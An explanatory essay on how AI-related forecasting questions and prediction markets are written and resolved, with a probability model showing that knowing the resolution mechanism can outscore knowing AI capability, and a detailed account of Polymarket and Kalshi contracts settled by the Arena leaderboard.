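# Forecasting How AI Questions Resolve Instead of What AI Can Do

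## How AI forecasting questions are written and settled

A forecasting question is a question about the future that comes with rules for deciding its answer. Websites such as Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi publish these questions, collect probabilities or bets while the answer is still open, and later declare an outcome, usually Yes or No. Readers often treat the resulting numbers as estimates of how likely an event is.

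Many of the questions are about AI, such as when a system will reach some score on a test, when a machine will prove a famous theorem, or which company will lead the Arena leaderboard (a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes) at the end of the month. The people who write them usually want to learn what AI systems will be able to do, but forecasters earn points or money for predicting what the platform will declare. That declaration also depends on tests, announcements, deadlines and officials. Someone who understands how these affect the result can forecast accurately with little insight into AI.

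### From a concern to a declared outcome

An author may wonder how good AI will become at research mathematics. Nobody can look up this ability, called the *target capability*, so the author needs a measurable proxy. A popular choice is the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003.

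"Will AI solve a Millennium problem?" is too loose to settle. The author has to write *resolution criteria*, the rules that determine which facts make the question resolve Yes or No, and these criteria differ considerably between questions. *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Manifold question with a deadline of June 2025, required two reputable papers and an AI as the primary solver. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Kalshi's contract, as reproduced in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, resolves Yes only if the Clay Institute officially announces an award, regardless of whether a person or an AI found the proof.

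The *resolution source* is the page, dataset or body whose statement the criteria rely on. For the Kalshi contract, it is the Clay Mathematics Institute, which has sole authority to award the prizes under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018). The *resolver* is the person, committee, token vote or AI system that applies the criteria and declares the outcome. The *resolution mechanism* is everything between the capability and that declaration, including testing, publication, tie-breaks and the final ruling.

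In 2026, AI became able to solve major open math problems, but the mechanisms for settling forecasting questions lagged behind. On 8 September, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community around Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, verified the result.

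Our imagined author now has an answer, but some of the forecasting questions are still unsettled. Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude pulled ahead, which fits badly with "operating independently". The Kalshi rules require a positive proof and exclude counterexamples, so traders could dispute whether a blow-up counts as a counterexample. The Clay Institute has called the Riemann proof historic but is withholding the $1 million until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), a news summary that rests on a single source.

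Forecasts had already varied with question wording a year earlier, in November 2025. The Metaculus community then gave a 38% chance of "yes" to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Its median date for the next solution by anyone was September 2031, while its median for a solution by an independent AI in a peer-reviewed journal was June 2035. Part of that gap of almost four years reflects doubt about whether AI or people would get there first, and part reflects the requirements for peer review and independence. Readers cannot tell from the dates alone how much each contributes.

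### Prices and scores

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if the question resolves Yes and nothing otherwise. The *market price* is the price of such a contract. A trader who thinks Yes has a 60% chance and sees a price of 40 cents expects to gain 20 cents per contract, so the trader buys, which pushes the price up. People therefore commonly read a price of 40 cents as a probability of 40%.

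The reading is reasonable as long as one remembers which event the market pays out on. Mowshowitz relays that after the Riemann proof, the price on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% in about a week. (P versus NP asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.) The same market gave 16% to a verified answer within the 37 days left in 2026, which Mowshowitz thought too high. That 16% is the price on a proof being both found and verified in those 37 days, which is a narrower event than a proof being found.

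The *Brier score* is a common measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, averaged over *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community forecast on questions that resolved in 2021.

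Manifold and Metaculus both ran versions of the June 2025 Millennium question. Manifold's market stood at 8% at one point, while 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* put the chance at 0.8%. No AI solved one in time, so the Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.08² = 0.0064 and 0.008² = 0.000064. The scores differ by a factor of 100, although both groups thought the event very unlikely. If an AI had succeeded, the scores would have been about 0.85 and 0.98.

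Suppose a forecaster believes that the platform will declare Yes with probability *q*, and reports *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper: honesty is the best policy. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which punishes confident errors much more heavily. Under either rule, *q* is the probability of a declaration. What the forecaster thinks about the capability matters to the score only so far as it changes *q*.

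### Who settles on each platform

Metaculus forecasters compete for points, and for cash in tournaments. Only administrators may resolve a question, and they follow the written criteria wherever possible. They can resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question is unclear. Nobody gets a score in either case. Metaculus acknowledges that some questions are meant to track what a named source publishes, while others use the source as a stand-in for the truth, and that it is often impossible to tell which kind a question is.

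Manifold uses play money, and the person who creates a question also settles it. Moderators can correct a blatantly wrong ruling, but Manifold tells them to leave a defensible ruling alone, even if the creator defends it poorly.

People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. A second dispute leads to a vote by holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market Outcomes*, the exchange applies each contract's terms to information from the source named in the contract. Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee makes the decision, according to *How Markets Are Settled*, a help page from Underdog, which offers Kalshi's markets to its own customers.

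### Early warnings about trivial pathways

People who wrote AI questions noticed this problem early. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) asked for forecasting targets that are "accurate indicators" of important events. Such a target is very likely to be reached if the event has occurred or nearly occurred, and very unlikely to be reached otherwise. Dafoe warned that a target becomes noisy if it depends on irrelevant factors, such as whether researchers happen to adopt it as a symbol.

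A fuller catalogue followed from the small company Parallel. Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019), in *Dictionary*, offered shared definitions for AI forecasting questions, and an accompanying guide, Parallel's *Best practices for question writing*, lists six ways in which a question can miss the uncertainty that its author had in mind:

- Ambiguity: a key term, such as "AGI", has many meanings.
- Underspecification: the criteria are silent on a possible case. An article might find that speech recognition software beats people in some domains and loses in most others.
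- Spurious resolution: an odd event satisfies the wording. A question about the nationalisation of an AI lab could resolve Yes because the US government took over Ford, which has a self-driving car division.
- Failed parameter tuning: a badly chosen number spoils the question. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may differ greatly from the date for 99.999%, because of a few odd jobs such as "underwater basket weaving".
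- Incentive problems: the best-scoring answer differs from the honest one. Nobody collects points for having predicted the end of the world.
- Trivial pathways: a cause unrelated to the intended uncertainty by itself largely decides how the question resolves.

Parallel describes a trivial pathway as one that "screens off" the intended pathways. The phrase comes from probability theory and means that once you know about the trivial pathway, learning about the others barely changes your forecast. One of the guide's example questions is when a superhuman agent will play the video game Angry Birds without hardcoded knowledge. The question writer presumably cares about physical reasoning, since the game requires predicting how structures fall. But few people were actively interested in the yearly contest, and performance had declined. The forecast therefore depends on whether anyone with enough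 money and competence decides to try.

Another question is how sample-efficient the best agent for the strategy game Dota 2 will be in 2020, meaning how little practice it will need. The hard part ought to be learning in a huge environment that the player only partly sees. A forecaster could instead predict whether OpenAI, which had built a leading Dota 2 agent, would build a new one.

The remaining example is whether, in some two-year interval before 2024, the compute used in the largest AI training run will grow less than 32-fold. Growing 32-fold in two years means doubling about every five months. The interesting drivers of this growth are the price of computing and how well training spreads across many chips. But very large runs are rare, so a gap between two of them could make the question resolve Yes even if both drivers improved as expected. Forecasters may do better by counting how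 often laboratories attempt such runs.

Parallel presents these as sketches and gives no figures on how common the problem is. The decision to try a task is also not entirely unrelated to its difficulty. Teams may avoid Angry Birds partly because it is hard, and OpenAI's decision on Dota 2 would depend partly on what a better agent would cost to train. A forecast of who will try can therefore be weak evidence of difficulty.

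### The letter, the spirit and who pays

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) sorts bad questions by what is wrong with them. *Ambiguous* questions have no clear rule for settling some outcomes. In 2016, for example, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. They needed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the ruling after making it. *Misaligned* questions may have clear criteria, but the criteria don't match what the question's author cares about. *Uncompelling* questions fail to interest forecasters, which matters most on sites where curiosity is the main reward.

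Gil's example of misalignment is a 2006 contract on the betting exchange Tradesports that would pay $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace by 31 July. North Korea fired seven missiles on 4 July, but the contract's rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The department declined to say whether the missiles had left North Korean airspace, calling such details a matter of national security, so the contract expired at zero.

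Fortnow (2006), in *A Predictions Markets Mess*, concluded that such markets no longer predict whether a launch occurs, "just whether the DoD would acknowledge it". skirchner (2006), in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*, said much the same of the trading that continued after the launch. In Gil's more favorable reading, traders seem to have assumed that any launch would be confirmed, so their prices did give the asker useful information about missiles, and the traders were the ones harmed. Both readings can be right for different weeks, because the uncertainty was mostly about North Korea before 4 July and entirely about the Pentagon and the exchange afterwards.

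An example with invented numbers illustrates Gil's point about who is worse off. Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of happening, and the department has a 50% chance of confirming it if it does. The question then has a 30% chance of resolving yes. A forecaster who follows the question's exact wording reports 30% and expects a Brier score of 0.21, but an asker who takes that figure for the chance of a launch will think a launch is half as likely as it is. A forecaster who answers what the asker meant reports 60%, which is the right chance of a launch. Because that forecaster expects a worse score of 0.30, forecasters who want to win will learn to follow the exact wording.

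With enough money at stake, traders may go further and influence the result that settles the question. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket question on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Deleted posts lowered the count, so somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted some. He did, and several traders made over $10,000.

### Three different faults

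A poor proxy, an ambiguous rule and a forecast that depends on the resolution mechanism are easily confused. The Ford case is a poor proxy because, although a clerk could apply the rule, a Yes would be no evidence either way about state control of AI research. The cultured-meat bet had an ambiguous rule, though a restaurant menu is a fair sign of whether the product has reached the market. Better drafting can help with both problems.

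A forecast can depend on how a question is settled even when the rule is clear and the proxy is decent. Gil classifies the missile contract as a case of misalignment but grants that Pentagon statements normally accompany launches, so the choice of source was not obviously foolish. Kalshi's Millennium contract is a clearer example. Its criterion, "The institute announces an award", is very plain, and because the institute pays only for accepted solutions, an award is good evidence that somebody has solved a problem. Before the proofs of 2026, Solflare showed 13% for an award before 2028 and 38% for one before 2030, and those prices reflected judgements about both mathematics and the institute. With Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis settled, a trader in the same contract mainly needs to know how long the Clay Institute will take to announce an award.

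## Why an accurate forecast can say little about capability

Forecasters are unsure of both the capability and the mechanism on most questions, unlike the Clay Institute contract. A small probability model shows how each kind of knowledge affects a forecaster's score, and how little one may learn about AI from a good score.

Let *C* be 1 if AI systems have the target capability by the deadline, and 0 if they don't. Let *M* be 1 if the resolution mechanism would register the capability by then, supposing it existed. For that, somebody has to run the test and publish the result in time, and the resolver has to accept it. The declared outcome *R* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and it is Yes only if both conditions hold:

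*R* = *C* × *M*

This ignores spurious resolutions, where a question resolves Yes without the capability.

### Three forecasters and one question

Suppose the capability has a 50% chance of existing, the mechanism has a 30% chance of registering it, and the two are independent. The question then has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of resolving Yes. Three forecasters know these figures, and two of them have additional information.

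The mechanism specialist knows *M*, perhaps from hearing whether the only lab with a candidate system will publish before the deadline. If the lab won't publish, the specialist forecasts 0 and is right. If it will, the specialist forecasts 0.5, which scores 0.25 whether the question resolves yes or no. The probability of publication is 0.3, so the expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

The capability specialist knows *C*, perhaps from having used an unreleased model. If the capability is missing, this forecaster also answers 0 and is right. If it exists, the forecaster answers 0.3 and has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average over both cases is 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105.

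The uninformed forecaster always answers 0.15 and has an expected Brier score of 0.1275 (0.15 × 0.85), about half the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast at the base rate can do well when most outcomes go the same way.

The mechanism specialist wins, but a reader who wanted to learn about AI should have asked the capability specialist. *Mutual information* measures the difference. It is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a yes-or-no variable with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

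H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information between a forecast *F* and the capability is H(*C*) − H(*C* | *F*), the uncertainty before seeing the forecast minus the average uncertainty afterwards.

The mechanism specialist's answer depends only on *M*, which is unrelated to *C*. A reader who sees either answer still gives the capability a 50% chance, so the answer and *C* have zero mutual information. An answer of 0.5 does show how likely the specialist thinks the capability is, but the reader already had that figure. The capability specialist answers 0 when the capability is missing and 0.3 when it exists. A reader who knows how this forecaster works can therefore tell which is true and gains the full 1 bit, even though this forecaster has the worse score.

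### Which knowledge pays

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Write *c* for the probability of *C* and *m* for the probability of *M*. Anyone who gives a yes-or-no event its correct probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The mechanism specialist has something left to be wrong about only when *M* = 1, and the capability specialist only when *C* = 1, so their expected scores are:

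Knowing only *M*: *m* · *c*(1 − *c*)

Knowing only *C*: *c* · *m*(1 − *m*)

Dividing both by *cm* leaves 1 − *c* and 1 − *m*, so knowing the mechanism gives the better score exactly when *m* < *c*. Knowing about the condition that is less likely to hold helps more because that condition rules out a Yes more often, and a forecaster who sees it fail can safely answer 0.

The uninformed forecaster's score is *cm*(1 − *cm*). Knowing *M* lowers it by *c*²*m*(1 − *m*), and knowing *C* lowers it by *cm*²(1 − *c*). In the example, these reductions are 0.0525 and 0.0225, so learning about the mechanism reduces the score 2.3 times as much as learning *C*.

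A logarithmic score, the kind Metaculus uses, ranks the forecasters in the same order. The expected penalties are 0.30 bits for the mechanism specialist, 0.44 for the capability specialist and 0.61 for the uninformed forecaster. The mechanism specialist again beats the capability specialist exactly when *m* < *c*.

Knowing the capability improves a forecaster's expected logarithmic score by 0.17 bits, which is the mutual information between *C* and *R*. Mutual information is symmetric, so the question's author will also learn only 0.17 bits about the capability, on average, from the declared outcome. A Yes would prove that the capability exists, but the question resolves No 85% of the time, and a No only lowers the chance that the capability exists from 50% to 41%.

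### What a price of 15 cents can mean

Readers of a prediction market usually see a price without knowing what traders believe about each condition. A price of 0.15 could come from 0.5 × 0.3, as in the example, but also from 0.3 × 0.5, from 0.2 × 0.75, or from a capability that certainly exists and has a 15% chance of registering in time. If the example's two probabilities are reversed, the capability specialist gets 0.075 and the mechanism specialist 0.105, so the price doesn't show which kind of expertise the market rewards more.

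Since *m* can't exceed 1, *c* must be at least as high as the price, which here is 0.15. A price of 0.90 would be more informative, because *c* would have to be at least 0.90. Low prices on AI milestones are therefore the easiest to misread. They can look like doubts about AI when traders mostly doubt that the question's formal requirements will be met. Price changes are ambiguous too. A rise from 0.15 to 0.30 could mean that the capability has become certain, or that a lab has promised to publish sooner.

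All this assumes that the price equals the probability of a Yes. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists the conditions for this, including traders who are indifferent to risk, no fees and enough trading.

Comparing two platforms gives limited help in estimating *c*. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026), which compares Polymarket and Kalshi, notes that two contracts can end with the same answer even if their rules differ for cases that never arose. Suppose one platform shows 0.25 and another 0.15 for the same capability. If traders on both agree about *c*, the second platform's mechanism is 60% as likely as the first's to register the capability, but *c* could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

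Comparing forecasts for several deadlines helps separate whether people expect an event from when they expect it. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) did this with Polymarket prices in *Whether Is Not When*. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the contract for a strike by 28 February was priced at 0.20 and the one for a strike by 31 December at 0.75. Dividing the first price by the second gives 0.27, the chance that a strike would come by the end of February if it came by the end of the year. Someone who saw only the 0.20 might have concluded that traders doubted there would be a strike at all.

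Across 282 of these sets, prices added 0.25 bits of information beyond base rates about whether the event would happen. They added only 0.04 bits about when it would happen, compared with assuming an equal chance every day, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Yet bets on timing accounted for $836 million of traders' gains and losses, compared with $662 million for bets on whether the event would happen.

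These were military and diplomatic events, whose dates governments often keep secret. The dates that matter for AI questions may be easier to learn, since anyone can look up when a leaderboard will be checked to settle a contract. The low figure for timing information may therefore not apply to AI questions.

### Labs that publish because they succeeded

Independence is the model's most doubtful assumption. Labs choose what to test and what to announce, and they often announce something because it worked. A forecaster who learns that an announcement is coming therefore also learns something about the capability.

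To include this, let *M* now mean that a lab publishes a result on the relevant test before the deadline, whether good or bad. Suppose it does so with probability 0.45 if the capability exists and 0.15 if it doesn't. The overall chance of publication is still 0.30. By Bayes' rule,

P(*C* = 1 | *M* = 1) = (0.5 × 0.45) / 0.30 = 0.75.

Learning that a result is coming raises the chance that the capability exists from 50% to 75%. The mechanism specialist can now answer 0.75 instead of 0.5, and expects a Brier score of 0.056. The capability specialist expects 0.124. This dependence therefore widens the mechanism specialist's lead, but it also makes the mechanism specialist's forecast somewhat informative about AI.

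The improvement for the reader is a modest 0.08 bits, because the lab stays silent 70% of the time and silence only lowers the chance of the capability to 39%. The strongest case for the objection is a lab that never publishes a failure and publishes 60% of its successes. Publication then proves success, and the mechanism specialist gets every question right, with a perfect Brier score of 0. But silence still leaves a 29% chance that the capability exists, so even these perfect forecasts carry only 0.40 bits about it and leave the reader with more than half of the original uncertainty.

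Some evidence suggests that labs publish selectively. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. They argue that developers choose benchmarks to tell a story of progress. This fits the idea that labs publish good results, but it doesn't provide the two probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, because nobody outside the labs sees the results they left out.

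A published score can also be partly due to luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a platform where chatbots compete in pairs, then released the best. The highest of 27 noisy scores will tend to overstate the model's ability.

Developers are sometimes less likely to publish a benchmark score when their model would do well. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The strongest models are already near or past the useful range of both tests, and developers have moved on to harder ones. A missing score may also reflect cost or strategy, so it proves little either way, and it would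 be a mistake to read it as a failure.

Safety concerns could have a similar effect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry about releasing these models. For a question that counts only public models, a forecaster might then have to swap the two probabilities, to 0.15 with the capability and 0.45 without it. With those values, news of an upcoming release would lower the chance that the lab has the capability from 50% to 25%.

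So the objection is right that a forecast of the mechanism can be evidence about AI. The strength and even the direction of that evidence depend on why this lab would publish this result.

### Short deadlines and distant thresholds

The condition *m* < *c* suggests where each kind of knowledge should matter most. The probabilities below are again invented, and *C* and *M* are independent.

| Question | *c* | *m* | Chance of Yes | Score knowing only *M* | Score knowing only *C* | Score knowing neither |
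|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold nearly met, two weeks left | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.019 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| The example above | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.105 | 0.128 |
| Distant threshold, ten years left | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.018 | 0.148 |

With two weeks left and models almost at the threshold, nearly everyone agrees about the capability. Confirming it improves a forecaster's score by less than 0.01, while knowing whether a qualifying result will appear in time removes almost all of the error. If the models' scores are public, skill at judging models gives even less of an edge, because other traders can look up the same numbers. A trivial pathway is most likely to decide the forecast in this situation.

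A deadline can strongly affect a contract's price. Fan and colleagues looked at contracts on events that did happen, using prices from one day before the first report. The median price was 0.10 when the deadline fell within a day after the event, and 0.78 when it fell at least 90 days after. A trader who was sure an event would happen but unsure of its date would have had good reason to pay little for a contract with a near deadline.

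Over ten years, labs have plenty of time to run a test and publish the result, so most of the doubt is about whether AI will have the capability. In the table's last row, perfect knowledge of *C* would improve the score by 0.130, and perfect knowledge of *M* would improve it by 0.004. Nobody can know *C* for certain a decade ahead, but a forecaster whose rough sense of AI progress captured 3% of that 0.130 gain would do about as well as one who knew everything about the mechanism.

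A long horizon doesn't always make *m* large, though. Developers who stopped reporting MMLU scores might also stop reporting scores on whichever test a ten-year question names, and a website can disappear. If *m* falls to 0.15 for these reasons, it is below *c* again, and the best forecast depends mostly on whether anyone will keep the test going.

Reading a contract's rules takes an hour, while learning to judge the next generation of models may take years. A forecaster with 50 open questions may therefore reasonably study how the questions resolve, even when AI capability matters more to the score.

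### Beliefs about an event and beliefs about its resolution

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It proposes a prediction market where traders can submit evidence along with their bets, and where the evidence can settle the question. In its running example, traders bet on which language model is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and the market closes once it has collected a set number of them. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The winner is then drawn by a lottery that gives each model a weight of exp(score/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much chance is involved.

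Suppose a trader expects one model to score 0.9 and the other 0.6. At τ = 0.5, the better model wins the lottery 65% of the time. Even if the trader is certain which model is better, they should pay no more than 65 cents for a contract on that model. Hossain and colleagues distinguish the trader's belief about the event from their belief about the resolution, and their market elicits the latter.

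Lowering τ to 0.1 would raise the better model's chance to 95% and bring the two beliefs closer together. It would also make the market easier to manipulate, since traders could hold back questions that their favorite model gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove that by withholding evidence, a trader can shift their own probabilities for the outcome by a total of at most *w*/τ, where *w* is the trader's share of all the evidence collected. For a trader with 5% of the evidence, the limit is 0.1 at τ = 0.5 and 0.5 at τ = 0.1. Raising τ therefore makes this kind of manipulation harder, but it also makes the market more likely to pick the worse model.

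Hossain and colleagues say that the two beliefs coincide in ordinary markets because traders can't affect the resolution. That is true if "the event" means whatever the platform will declare, but not if it means the target capability. None of the three forecasters in the model can affect the resolution, yet the uninformed one gives the capability a 50% chance and a Yes resolution 15%.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, finds that ordinary prices reflect both how likely the event is and how traders expect a dispute vote to go, at least on platforms where token holders vote on disputes. Casual readers can't see these two parts in the price.

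Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a Polymarket question about whether US forces had entered Iran. They had carried out an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter jet, but most traders thought this didn't count. The price fell almost to zero before the question resolved Yes.

One common test of trading skill compares an account's profits with what it would have earned if the side of each bet had been chosen at random. By that test, the people who bet on No were unskilled, although they knew about the rescue and had misjudged only the ruling. Nechepurenko's own measure, the share of a price's total movement that came before the news broke, can't distinguish traders who foresaw the event from those who foresaw how the resolver would read the rules. Nechepurenko knew of no diagnostic that could, and wondered whether the distinction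 is meaningful.

Trading data make this hard because, in the model, someone who buys a contract at price *p* earns *R* − *p*, and neither *C* nor *M* appears separately. After a No, the payout is the same whether AI fell short or a lab published a day late. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) notes that Polymarket markets with identical payouts can differ in how late the source published, whether anyone disputed the result and whether the rules were clarified along the way. A researcher who recorded those details could at least sort the failures by cause. Asking about publication in a separate question would help too.

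Fan and colleagues' method, which came out five months after Nechepurenko's remark, isolates when traders expect the event to happen, but not whether they expect the resolver to count it. All contracts in a set usually share the same wording apart from the date. If traders think there is a 10% chance that the resolver will reject the event, every price in the set falls by a tenth and the ratios between them stay the same. A price of 0.75 on the December contract could mean that traders see a 75% chance of the event happening by then and are sure it would count, or that they see an 83% chance of it happening and a 90% chance that it would count.

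## Leaderboard snapshots and the monthly "best AI model" contracts

Every month, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet on who will have the best AI model at the end of the month. The deadline is close, the scores are public, and both platforms settle the bet using one web page, the text leaderboard of Arena (formerly LMArena, and before that Chatbot Arena). A trader therefore has to predict what that page will show at a given hour.

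### From votes to a score

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. On the usual scale, a model with score *a* beats a model with score *b* with probability

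P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the scores that best fit all the votes at once. It originally used Elo, the chess rating system that updates players' scores after every game. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it switched because Bradley–Terry gave more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

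Voters may favor long, neatly formatted answers regardless of their content. LMSYS (2024) introduced *style control*, which accounts for answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items when calculating scores. If voters tend to choose longer answers no matter which model wrote them, style control lowers a wordy model's score to offset the estimated effect of length. Arena's default leaderboard has style control on, but the monthly contracts use the version with it off, so votes won through length or formatting still count fully toward a model's score.

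The scores are estimates, and their precision depends on the number of votes. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score. The 95% margin of error is roughly 22 points for a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, and about 7 points for one with 10,000. A worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the ranking code, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1,124 with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131.

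### How the contracts use the board

Kalshi and Polymarket will both settle their December 2026 contracts from the board of 31 December, but DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists several differences between them. Polymarket's contracts name companies, so a Google contract pays out if any eligible Google model is first. Each Kalshi contract names one model, so someone who bought Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would lose if another Google model overtook it. Kalshi checks the board at 10 a.m. Eastern Time and Polymarket checks it at noon, so a new leader that appeared at 11 a.m. would count only on Polymarket.

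The platforms also define first place differently. Polymarket uses the board's Rank column and breaks ties by Arena score, including decimals that the page doesn't show, then by alphabetical order of company name. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reproduces these tie-breaks for a year-end contract and gives the example of Google ranking ahead of xAI. Kalshi uses the Rank (UB) column and breaks ties by Arena score, then number of votes, then earlier release date.

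Rank (UB) is the best rank that a model could plausibly have, given the margins of error. It equals one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above the model's own, so several models can share first place. On 24 November, Carbon scored 1,539, and two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon, scored 1,528 and 1,523. Suppose each score had a margin of 6 points. Carbon's interval would start at 1,533 and Argon's would end at 1,534, so the two would tie for first. Neon's would end at 1,529, so it would rank second. Kalshi would break the tie by Arena score, and Carbon would win.

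The model with the highest score always wins under Kalshi's rule. No other model's interval can lie entirely above its own, so its best possible rank is first, and its score breaks any tie for that rank. Polymarket's rule has the same effect because Arena now gives each model a unique rank by score and shows ties only in a separate "rank spread". The further tie-breaks matter only when two scores are equal. If two models showed 1,530, Polymarket would compare the hidden decimals. If Kalshi used the displayed score, it would compare vote counts instead, and the platforms could pick different winners from the same leaderboard. Polymarket would use alphabetical order only if the scores matched to the last decimal.

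Ties could matter more under older rules. Polymarket's contract for November 2025, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, used alphabetical order as the first tiebreaker. Kalshi's contract for the end of 2025 treated a tie as a negative outcome, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*. One Kalshi user had noticed a tie on the leaderboard in August 2025.

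Similar-sounding contracts can resolve on quite different conditions. In December 2025, Polymarket also offered a version with style control on, as Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows. Another contract, on Polymarket Explorer, resolves Yes if Mistral has a model in first place, even tied, at any time before the end of 2026. Mistral could meet that condition by leading for a day in October, even if it ranked tenth on December 31.

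A contract on the "top AI model" that named no leaderboard would be much worse, since traders would have to guess what "top" meant to the resolver. Gu, Kagan and colleagues excluded contracts with ambiguous resolution criteria when they let an AI agent trade on Kalshi in April and May 2026 (*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, 2026). Kalshi's December rules name the page, the setting, the hour and the tie-breaks, so the remaining problem is mainly that the model leading the board may not be the best AI.

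### What a trader has to predict

Only a model on the leaderboard can win. Arena's listing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says a model generally has to be publicly available and needs at least 1,000 votes. Companies can collect votes before release by testing a model under a code name, so its score can appear almost immediately after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it joined the text leaderboard the next day. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) reports that it was already first by then.

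Other models take longer. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's change log, shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 joining a web-development board on 9 November but the text board only on 19 November. That ten-day gap is a third of a monthly contract's life. A trader who expects a strong model late in the month therefore has to estimate both when the company will release it and how quickly Arena will list it.

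Since July 2026, a new model can also get a score before people have voted on it. Arena trained a program called a reward model to predict which answer voters would prefer, and it uses these predictions in place of votes until enough human votes arrive. The resulting AutoEval score can be ready in under an hour. In Arena's tests, the better of two models had the higher AutoEval score over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points. Models within 5 points of each other are statistically indistinguishable even with human votes.

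Polymarket's December rules exclude any model with an AutoEval label. If OpenAI released a model on 30 December that immediately ranked first with an AutoEval score, Polymarket's OpenAI contract would still lose at noon the next day, even if human voters confirmed the lead in January. The Polymarket Explorer copy of the year-end contract uses the same leaderboard at the same time but has no such exclusion. Unless Polymarket has since added one, the two contracts could resolve in favor of different companies.

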